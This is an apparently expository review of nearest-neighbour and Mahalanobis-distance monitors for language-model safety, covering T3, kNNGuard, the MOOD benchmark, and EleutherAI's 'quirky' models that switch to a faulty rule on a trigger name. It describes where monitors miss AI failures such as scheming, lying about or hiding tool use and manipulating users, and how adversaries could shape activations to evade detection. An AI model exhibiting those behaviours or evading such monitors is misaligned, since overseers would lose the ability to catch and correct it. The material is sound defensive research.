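An operator could screen for harmful requests by flagging every input that is unlike known safe use, without having to describe the harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that guard models learn from examples of known harm, so defenders have to keep collecting new examples while an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the examples don't cover. They also argue that safe prompts concentrate in one region of an embedding space, and that an attack has to leave that region to exploit a model's weaknesses.

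A safety monitor based on this distance works only if harmful inputs lie far from known harmless ones, which is doubtful. A request for help forging a boarding pass can have the same length, grammar and vocabulary as a request for help printing one. New harmless inputs must also lie close to old ones, but people keep finding new harmless uses for an assistant.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reverses the test by flagging a query when its average distance to its nearest stored neighbours is small. It stores only harmful queries, because in its data they form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely. Its vectors are the probabilities that a model gives to certain first tokens of its answer, not activations. Flagging closeness avoids false alarms on unfamiliar harmless queries, but it misses new kinds of attack that are far from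 the stored ones, which is the failure that Ganguly and colleagues want to prevent.

### Counting neighbours among safe prompts

The system in *Trust The Typical*, called T3, doesn't read the language model's own activations. It uses text embeddings from three separate models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), scaled to length 1, and compares new prompts with about 40,000 safe ones. It also doesn't use the k-th nearest-neighbour distance directly. It draws a ball around each reference prompt that just reaches the k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and a ball around each new prompt that just reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. With m reference prompts, each new prompt gets four statistics:

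- precision, which is 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one reference prompt's ball and 0 otherwise
- density, the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km
- recall, the share of reference prompts that lie in the new prompt's own ball
- coverage, which is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

On the circle with k = 1, each of the five reference vectors has a ball that reaches 10 degrees to either side. An input at 15 degrees lies in two of these balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/5. An input at 55 degrees lies in none, so its precision and density are both 0. If these two inputs are the whole batch, their balls reach 40 degrees to either side. The ball around 15 degrees contains three reference vectors, so that input's recall is 3/5. The ball around 55 degrees contains two, so that input's recall is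 2/5. Coverage is 1 for both. If inputs at 54 and 56 degrees join the batch, the ball around 55 degrees shrinks to 1 degree and contains no reference vectors, so the recall and coverage of the input at 55 degrees fall to 0.

T3 computes precision, density, recall and coverage for each prompt in three embedding spaces, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above 0, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above 0, so precision and coverage add no information to the other two. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers of safe prompts and raises an alarm when a new prompt's numbers are unusual.

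Recall and coverage depend on what else is in the batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe prompt in a batch of n safe prompts has an average recall of k/n. The same symmetry argument applies to a lone attack in a batch of otherwise safe prompts. A stored safe prompt is as likely as a safe prompt in the batch to be among the attack's closest neighbours, so the average recall is again k/n, wherever the attack lies. Recall and coverage therefore give no information about a lone attack. They help when many similar attacks arrive together and lie close to one another, as when a benchmark supplies hundreds or thousands at once.

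In published results on four test sets, T3's FPR95 was at most 1.6% with all four statistics, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch. An operator would probably see rates closer to the second range if attacks are rare. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, which proposes testing whole batches of prompts, also identifies dilution by harmless traffic as a difficulty.

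### What the published error rates measure

On OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2.0%. Ganguly and colleagues compare that FPR95 with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model they call the best baseline. Three of their other baselines had lower FPR95s than DuoGuard, though still much higher than T3's: Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier (51.7%), and the guard models PolyGuard (53.2%) and Llama Guard 3 (70.0% when it gives a probability instead of a verdict).

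These FPR95 percentages are probably shares of harmful prompts that the detector let through while accepting 95% of safe ones, although the paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged. On OR-Bench, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's two versions have an FPR95 of 22.17% and 25.17%. These are 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either percentage. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. If that also holds for OffensEval, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reduction in false alarms that the paper reports would then be a reduction in misses.

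The table compares the support vector machine version of T3 with DuoGuard and with a plain nearest-neighbour score on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B embeddings. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95.

| Harmful inputs | T3 | Nearest neighbours | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 0.994 / 2% | 0.803 / 90% | 0.827 / 75% |
| HatEval, hateful posts | 0.990 / 4% | 0.837 / 81% | 0.789 / 81% |
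| AdvBench | 0.958 / 17% | 0.425 / 100% | 0.824 / 93% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 / 45% | 0.672 / 96% | 0.682 / 99% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 / 59% | 0.560 / 96% | 0.801 / 96% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 / 68% | 0.379 / 100% | 0.775 / 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 / 88% | 0.221 / 100% | 0.853 / 81% |
| XSTest | 0.580 / 88% | 0.450 / 100% | 0.842 / 78% |

The plain nearest-neighbour score fails on the last six sets, which contain harmful requests and jailbreaks. On four of them its AUROC is below 0.5, meaning that harmful prompts were usually closer to the reference set than safe ones. This is probably because many of the harmful requests are short, plain instructions, which are also common in the reference set. The safe prompts also include long, rambling messages that have no close neighbours.

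T3 does better on such cases, perhaps because its final step flags both unusually high and unusually low values, so a prompt inside too many reference balls can trigger an alarm, as can a prompt inside none. If so, T3 succeeds on these sets partly by detecting prompts that are too typical, whereas the argument was that attacks must leave the region of normal use.

### Safe and harmful prompts from different datasets

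Dataset style is a confounder in these results too. The safe prompts are mostly instructions and questions from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections for training assistants, while OffensEval and HatEval consist of social-media posts. A detector that flagged any social-media post, offensive or not, would also do very well. The comparison lacks the obvious control, a set of harmless posts from the same platforms.

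The same doubt applies to T3's transfer to new domains and languages. Its AUROC was above 0.995 for harmful requests about computer code and about human resources, but the safe prompts came from the general collection, so T3 may have separated the two groups by subject alone. Across 14 languages, the AUROC for toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm leaves the same geometric trace in every language. The result could be explained equally well by the prompts differing from the reference set in some way unrelated to harm. The experiment had no matching set of harmless prompts in each language to distinguish the two explanations.

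Some tests take both safe and toxic prompts from one source, such as OR-Bench, whose safe prompts are ones that assistants tend to refuse. With 3,500 of these safe prompts as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 and an FPR95 of 25%, compared with 0.891 and 15% for Llama Guard 3's plain verdicts. This is the best evidence for T3 because a difference in source can't explain all of the result, but T3's lead over guard models is much smaller than on OffensEval.

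The other such test used hh-rlhf, a conversation dataset from Bai and colleagues in which people chose the better of two responses. The test treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method performed at about chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because even the chosen responses contain lists of profanities. However, their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of four equal sources for T3's main reference set, which they describe in the main text as free of toxic examples.

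Another test used 46 attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, such as "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". The AUROC for separating them from ordinary Dolly instructions was 0.98. This is encouraging, but real questions from chemistry students would have been a harder and more useful comparison. Distances do well when the task is only to keep an assistant on its subject. With mathematics problems as the reference set and questions about philosophy or cooking as the unfamiliar inputs, nearly every method was close to perfect.

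T3 added little to generation time in the one setting that Ganguly and colleagues measured. They built it into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and checked each response every 20 tokens as it was generated. This lengthened generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and by 6.0% for 5,000. The model was OPT-125M, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the largest of T3's embedding models, and the reference set held only 1,000 prompts. A larger model takes longer to generate each token, so the checks would add a smaller percentage, but the processor may also have less idle time to run them. A detector that uses the model's own activations does not need the embedding models.

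### Neighbours with labels

kNNGuard does read activations. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, present it as a guardrail that needs no training. Its reference set, or bank, contains 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts for each use. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, gives the full calculation:

1. Put an instruction before the prompt that asks the model to judge whether the prompt is allowed, and take the last token's activation at nine evenly spaced layers.
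2. At each layer, subtract the bank's mean from every entry, divide by the bank's standard deviation and scale the result to length 1.
3. Find the 13 bank prompts with the smallest cosine distances, and let them vote on whether the new prompt is unsafe.
4. Average the votes over the layers, with more weight on layers that separate the bank's safe and unsafe prompts well.

If neighbour i is at distance dᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe neighbour and 0 for a safe one, the vote at one layer is

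(y₁/d₁ + … + y₁₃/d₁₃) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/d₁₃).

A second vote uses text embeddings in the same way. The system uses whichever vote is clearly further from 0.5, or blends the two if neither is.

Because kNNGuard relies on labels, it classifies prompts rather than detecting unfamiliar ones. With three neighbours instead of 13, two safe ones at a distance of 0.1 and an unsafe one at 0.2, the vote is 5/(10 + 10 + 5), or 0.2. If all three are ten times as far away, every term shrinks by the same factor and the vote is still 0.2. A prompt unlike anything in the bank can therefore get a confident verdict of "safe" if its nearest neighbours happen to be safe. Papernot and McDaniel's method had the same weakness. The instruction in the first step also means that the activation partly reflects the model's assessment of the prompt, so it isn't a neutral record of the prompt.

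*kNNGuard* (2026), an article by the security company Mindgard, gives results for six uses of the system, which Mindgard developed with Lancaster University. The average F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of unsafe prompts that the system catches, was 87.4%. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate added up to 26.3%. The system took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 for a fine-tuned model that keeps assistants on topic and 455 for a fine-tuned safety classifier. Building the bank took 7.95 seconds.

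F1 was much higher on subjects than on safety. It was 99.1% for coding instructions, 99.3% for code and 95.3% for medical prompts. If 87.4% is the plain average of all six categories, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) must average about 77%. Mindgard reports 79.2% for the safety classifier on the uses it was built for. The two figures may not cover the same prompts, but they are no evidence that 100 examples beat a trained safety model on safety. The stronger result is that an operator can change the policy quickly by changing the bank.

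Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. On safety prompts of up to 256 tokens, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.810 on Qwen and 0.746 on Gemma. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the AUROC of the activation vote alone fell to 0.587 and 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The bank contained only short prompts, and the last token's activation shifts as a prompt gets longer.

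In a related test of whether an answer agrees with a source passage, Ronchetti also measured the distances. The average cosine distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 for short inputs to 0.869 for long ones on Qwen, and from 0.676 to 0.842 on Gemma. The activations therefore contained evidence that the long inputs were unfamiliar, but the vote did not take this into account. An operator could use the same distances both for the vote and to flag inputs for which the vote isn't trustworthy, without another pass through the model.

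A second bank of 100 long prompts, used for any input over 256 tokens, raised the activation vote's average AUROC on long safety prompts from 0.554 to 0.722. Reading the activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828. Mixing short and long prompts in one bank of the same size worked less well and lowered the AUROC on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma.

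Text embeddings sometimes worked better than activations. On long safety prompts with the second bank, the vote over text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.894, well above the activation vote. For checking answers against passages, embeddings were near chance at every length, while activations reached at least 0.992 on short inputs. Embeddings seem to be enough when a prompt's topic shows that it is harmful, but judging whether an answer follows from a passage requires a model that has compared the two.

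### Adding a distance to a guard model

A distance can also supplement a guard model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests this with a benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Existing guard models were trained on most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 labelled conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out.

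The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, not a nearest-neighbour one. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's own activations on safe conversations, taken from the final layer at the last token. They combined the two scores as

guard score + λ × distance,

and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. No unfamiliar failures went into that choice. The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of each test set that the monitor caught when the guard model was Gemma 2 9B.

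| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
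| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The paper's headline result, in the last row, is a rise in the average from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes the familiar kinds of harm. For the seven unforeseen kinds alone, the average rises slightly more, from 31.3% to 38.1%. Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. The monitor still barely detects lying about tools or writing insecure code.

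The gain also depends on the choice of activation. With each entry's average or maximum over all tokens, or with activations from the model before guard training, the distance raised the overall average only to between 39.3% and 40.6%. This comparison used the same test sets, so 44.8% may be a little optimistic. A simpler way to catch more failures is to let the guard model alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, which raised its average to 44.1%.

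In at least one model family, using a larger model was a poor substitute for adding the distance score. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 36.7% on average with both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity added, while a model with 32 billion parameters and no added score caught 36.0%.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on benign novelty (input that is unfamiliar but harmless), the researchers machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. The same combined monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so by this measure the harmless translations were far more unfamiliar than code with deliberate security holes. Adding perplexity instead raised the average share of failures caught to 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

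The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands have such an effect because a Gaussian measure of distance divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations with a variance of 1 in the direction that separates Swahili from English, and Swahili lies 100 units away. This direction then adds 10,000 to the squared distance of a Swahili conversation. Including 20 Swahili examples raises the variance to about 6, which reduces the contribution to about 1,700. With 20 examples in 40,000, the contribution cannot exceed about 2,000, however far away the new group lies.

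The MOOD experiments didn't include a nearest-neighbour score, so the effect of 20 examples on one has to be inferred. With k = 1, they would probably help a great deal. The nearest neighbour of a new Swahili conversation would be a stored Swahili conversation, so the large gap between the languages would no longer add to the distance. The distance would still be somewhat longer than usual, because 20 examples cover a region thinly. If Swahili and English conversations are equally varied and vary in 20 dimensions, the typical distance would be larger by a factor of (40,000/20)^(1/20), or about 1.46. Some false alarms would remain if the threshold is less than 46% above the typical English distance.

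With k = 50, the 20 Swahili examples would barely lower the score of a new Swahili conversation. They can fill at most 20 of the 50 nearest places, so the 50th neighbour would still be an English conversation, the 30th nearest instead of the 50th nearest. As in the circle example, k is too large for the group, so the operator would need well over 50 Swahili examples or a smaller k. Storing each of the 20 examples three times would also work, because the 50th place would then go to the 17th closest Swahili conversation, but a large k would then protect less against mistakes in the reference set.

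Either repair makes Swahili familiar, so it also brings harmful Swahili conversations closer to the reference set. The guard model then has to recognise them without much help from the distance. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so its results don't show how much the repair weakens protection.

### Whether to accept benign false alarms

The MOOD researchers argue that the false alarms are worth having. A guard model is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so those inputs most need a second look, and one missed catastrophe could be worse than many unnecessary checks. They also consider the false alarms temporary, because developers can inspect a harmless group once and add it to the reference set. This can take very little data, as with the 20 Swahili conversations.

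Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmless ones in Swahili and 100 are failures, split equally among the seven unforeseen kinds. The threshold produces about 10,000 alarms on familiar safe conversations with or without the distance. Adding the distance catches about seven more failures but also flags 984 of the Swahili conversations. That adds only about 10% to the reviewers' work, but it affects nearly every conversation Swahili speakers have. The repair reduces the number of flagged Swahili conversations to 76.

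The consequence of an alarm matters more than the number of alarms. If an alarm only sends a conversation to a slower and better classifier, 984 extra checks may be justified to catch seven more failures. If it blocks the conversation, the assistant effectively stops working in Swahili, and complaints from the small group of people affected may take a long time to reach anyone.

The claim that false alarms are temporary is the weakest part of the case. The researchers knew that Swahili was causing the false alarms and had harmless examples ready. In practice, someone has to notice the pattern among thousands of alarms, be able to read the language, and confirm that the examples are harmless. Similar work is then needed for each new kind of harmless input, such as another language, a new product or a new file format. Chen and colleagues found false alarms on harmless inputs from two new sources,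 which suggests that such cases are common.

The benefit also shrinks when an adversary causes the failures, because people who train a model or write its inputs can shape its activations to look ordinary. Current evidence better supports using a large distance to trigger a further check than to refuse an input. Operators should measure false alarms separately for each language and each kind of user, because the 1% false-alarm rate in MOOD hid a rate of 98.4% for one group.

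## Whether distance predicts wrong answers and changed behaviour

An operator who sees a large distance might conclude that the input is unfamiliar, that the answer will be wrong, or that the model is behaving unusually. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, as in three invented cases from the airline's assistant.

| Case | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong answer? | Unusual behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
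| A passenger asks whether fares always fall at the last minute, a common question, and the assistant repeats the popular belief that they do | no | yes | no |
| A passenger books a flight in Finnish, a new language for the assistant, and gets the right ticket | yes | no | no |
| The name in an ordinary request makes the model switch to a faulty rule, which happens to give the right answer | no | no | yes |

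In the fares case, earlier passengers asked the same question, so its activation lies close to stored ones and its distance can't reveal the error. The answer's distance can't reveal it either if the stored answers contain the same mistake. An alarm on the Finnish booking would correctly identify an unfamiliar input, but it would be a false alarm for an operator who wants to catch errors. A detector's error rate therefore depends on which of the three questions the operator is asking.

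### Withholding poor summaries and translations

Selective generation means withholding an output when its predicted quality is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* tested whether distance can predict quality, using a summariser trained on BBC articles and an English-to-French translator. It measured relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use neighbours. Crowdworkers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources, and the translations were scored automatically.

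The table shows how well each score ranked the outputs by quality. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
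| Distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among BBC articles, distance was almost useless for predicting which summaries were good. It became useful only when the researchers mixed in other sources, probably because it distinguished sources that the summariser handles badly. Suppose half the inputs are BBC articles and half are chats, and every chat summary is worse than every BBC summary. A score that separates the two sources perfectly but ranks inputs at random within each has a τ of 0.5, because half of all pairs combine a BBC article with a chat.

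Perplexity has the opposite weakness. Its τ fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on a set of casual dialogues. The researchers combined the two scores by adding their percentile ranks. When they withheld summaries in order of the combined score, they removed those of Reddit posts and dialogues first and kept nearly all the summaries of BBC and CNN articles until they had withheld 30% of the total.

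Legal texts counted as out-of-distribution (OOD) because they came from a different source than the translator's training data, but the model translated them well. They shared many words with the training data, and the relative distance of the input detected them with an AUROC of only 0.389. For an operator concerned about quality, accepting them was the correct result.

### Distances for single tokens

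A decoder-only model, the usual design for today's assistants, generates its answer token by token, and averaging the tokens' activations can hide an error. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On most datasets, Mahalanobis distances computed from one averaged activation per response were about as good as random at picking out poor answers. Their alternative scores each token separately:

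1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and keep the token activations only from answers that are correct or good enough.
2. Fit a Gaussian to these activations at every layer.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer, then average the distances over the tokens.
4. Combine the layers' averages with a linear regression trained to predict answer quality.

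This method doesn't use neighbours either, and its last step makes it a supervised predictor because it requires graded answers. Keeping only good answers in the first step raised the quality measure substantially, by 0.2 to 0.3, on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

That measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the system discards the most suspicious ones first. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 to discarding them in the best possible order. The table gives results for Llama with the relative version of the distance. The last column shows results from predictors trained only on other datasets.

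| Questions | Probability of the answer | Distances | Both | Both, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | – |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Medical (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | – |

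Distances helped most with mathematics and medicine, but they were much worse than the answer's probability on trivia, where answers are short. The advantage often disappeared on new kinds of question. On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, the combination of distance and probability trained on other datasets did worse than probability alone, which needs no training. Another way of combining the two scores did better on new kinds of question, where it had the best average rank.

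The method adds 5% to 8% to generation time, while methods that compare several sampled answers to the same question add at least 315%. An operator who already has graded answers from the same task could therefore use token distances without slowing generation much, but the results give little reason to trust them on a different task.

### Distance from correct solutions to the same problem

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, tested whether the k-th nearest-neighbour distance predicts wrong answers. They used problem templates such as "{name} can peel {number} {food} a minute", with 100 each from school mathematics, finance and engineering. They generated 1,000 versions of each template, all with the same solution steps.

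The reference set for each template contained 200 of the model's correct responses to versions of that template, so the distance measured how far a response was from correct solutions to nearly the same problem. Each activation was the average over a response's tokens at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

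| Score of the response | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edits to the nearest stored response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 10th nearest-neighbour distance | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Nearest-neighbour distance helped predict errors where perplexity did not, but Mahalanobis distance was clearly better. The methods ranked in the same order in the LLaVA jailbreak test, which also had a small reference set.

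The second row is also a nearest-neighbour score, but it compares text instead of activations. It counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the closest stored one, adjusted for length. This score doesn't require access to the model's inner layers. It beat the nearest-neighbour score on activations in all three subjects, so the wording of the solution contained much of the signal.

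Averaged activations worked here, although they had mostly failed for Vazhentsev and colleagues. They probably worked because the 200 stored responses solve the same problem, so differences in subject and format don't obscure the differences between correct and incorrect reasoning. This also limits the method in practice, because an airline could build such a set for a fixed refund calculation but not for every question a passenger might ask.

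Mondorf and colleagues also searched for versions of each problem whose responses had a large Mahalanobis distance. After six rounds of search on the school problems, Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the selected versions correctly for the median template. Qwen 2.5 72B was 9.0% less accurate across all the versions explored than on the original problems, compared with 2.2% less accurate on versions chosen at random. False alarms hardly matter when searching for wrong answers this way, because the tester knows the correct answers and can check each response. Errors also tended to be worse at larger distances, with arithmetic slips at medium distances and badly wrong reasoning at large ones.

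### Distance to a different next token

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use geometry to connect unfamiliar inputs with false answers. An image classifier given a picture of an animal absent from its training data must still pick one of its known classes. The researchers regard this forced answer as a kind of hallucination, and treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary.

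One of their scores measures how far the final activation z would have to move before the model preferred another token. If w₁ and w₂ are the output vectors of the preferred token and an alternative, and the model adds no constants to its outputs, the distance to the boundary between them is

(w₁ − w₂)·z / ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "Saturday" and (0, 1) for "Sunday". An activation at (3, 1) favours "Saturday" and lies 1.41 from the boundary between the two words, while one at (2, 1.8) also favours "Saturday" but lies only 0.14 away. The full score divides each distance by the activation's length, then averages over the most likely alternatives and all tokens in the answer. A small distance is the warning sign here, unlike in a nearest-neighbour detector, which flags large ones.

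On three reasoning benchmarks, this score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.72 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.73 for Llama and 0.62 to 0.72 for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are close to the passenger's question about fares, the score reached 0.68 and perplexity 0.64. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with very short answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that distances did poorly on such questions.

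The method uses no reference set, so it doesn't measure whether an input resembles earlier ones. A model can be close to choosing a different token, or far from it, whether or not the question is familiar. The experiments support using geometry to estimate uncertainty about the next token, but they don't establish that hallucinations come from unfamiliar inputs.

### Models with a hidden faulty rule

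EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, built its "quirky" models to test for changed behaviour. It trained them to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". For questions about a city's population, for example, Bob's rule was a shortcut that was sometimes right. The group fitted the detectors only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether they could pick out Bob's among hard questions.

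In the first setting, from 2023, the average AUROC was 0.95. The score used only the outputs of small classifiers trained at each layer, not neighbours or raw activations. The result was also easier to achieve than it looks, because a detector could succeed just by picking up on the word "Bob".

EleutherAI then replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names absent from their reference data. The original method did significantly worse. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.871, the best of the detectors that used only trusted examples. The local outlier factor, which uses neighbours, scored 0.846.

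These detectors responded more to the change of rule than to wrong answers. The local outlier factor scored 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.807 where their answers differed. This suits an operator who wants to know whether the model has switched to another way of working, but many of the alarms would be false for one who wants to catch errors.

When EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors still worked well on arithmetic but did poorly on all the other tasks. The table gives AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues, averaged over all the detectors they tried, most of which didn't use neighbours.

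| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to switch rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, average of five tasks | 0.90 | 0.92 | yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | no |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | no |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | no |

The last three rows are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama's behaviour hardly changed and there was little to detect. The population and sentiment results are more worrying, since Llama did switch rules there and the detectors still performed at about chance. The population task had the added problem that even normal test questions differed from the reference set, because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and none of the hard ones. But detectors on Mistral worked despite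 the same shift.

Much of the difference between the models came down to how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. EleutherAI measured this as

S = ‖mean of Alice − mean of Bob‖² / total variance,

where the total variance adds up the variance of every entry. In the later tests by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

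The formula also suggests why a neighbour search would struggle. If both groups are equally spread out, the average squared distance between a Bob activation and an Alice activation is larger than the average between two Alice activations by a fraction of about S/2. The increase is 5% when S = 0.1, but only 0.5% when S = 0.01, which ordinary variation can easily hide. An operator can't calculate S in advance because doing so requires examples of the unusual behaviour.

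The model can carry a trace of the switch even when S is low. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 for activations on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.925 when EleutherAI replaced the activations with estimates of each attention head's effect on the answer. These estimates were worse on most other tasks, and combining them with activations brought no significant gain. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

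The experiments used simple tasks and deliberate triggers, so their results can't be used to estimate how often distance would detect spontaneous misbehaviour. On the MOOD benchmark, adding a distance to the guard model barely helped to detect lying about tools or insecure code. A model's behaviour can change in ways that matter to users while its activations stay close to normal ones.

### Feature collapse

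Sometimes a distance fails because the activation no longer contains the relevant difference, which never mattered during training. Researchers call this feature collapse. If φ(x) is the activation of input x, and a new input x′ has φ(x′) = φ(x), then

score(φ(x′)) = score(φ(x))

for every possible score. No choice of k, scaling or distance can separate the two inputs afterwards.

Suppose a network receives each request as two numbers, its tone t and its subject u, and learns only to recognise complaints. It can do this from tone alone, so its activation might be (t, 0). A question about tax law would then have the same activation as a flight request in the same tone.

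Another network might shrink the subject instead of removing it, producing the activation (t, 0.01u). If flight requests have subjects near 0 and the tax question has u = 5, their activations differ by about 0.05. The tax question would stand out by nearest-neighbour distance only if the usual gaps between stored activations were much smaller than 0.05. It could stand out more easily by Mahalanobis distance. If the subjects of flight requests have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second entries of their activations have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the tax question lies 50 standard deviations away.

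The remedy therefore depends on whether the network has removed the difference or only shrunk it. A different distance measure may recover a shrunken difference, but recovering a removed one requires another representation. An earlier layer may still contain the difference, since different texts start out as different token vectors. In Rumbelow's experiment, Bulgarian stood out from English at layer 4 but not at layer 20 with the same dictionary setting. Separate text embeddings are another option, though they may not reflect how the model itself uses the text.

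### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue that using a different distance measure can't solve the underlying problem, because a distance score measures how far an input's activation is from those seen in training, while the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. Their first argument is essentially feature collapse, in which a model gives unfamiliar inputs activations similar to those of familiar ones. The collapse was nearly complete in one of their examples, where the activations for dogs fell among those for cats and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

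Their second argument applies even when the activations contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Only some directions of variation separate the two, and a detector built from familiar inputs can't identify them. They tested this on four ImageNet classifiers by using the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most useful directions. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so an operator couldn't choose them once and reuse them.

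They also trained a linear classifier on both kinds of activation to estimate the best result that any distance could achieve, and they consider the differences it misses to be lost. For the largest model they tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nearest-neighbour score can follow curved boundaries and so could find differences that a linear classifier misses.

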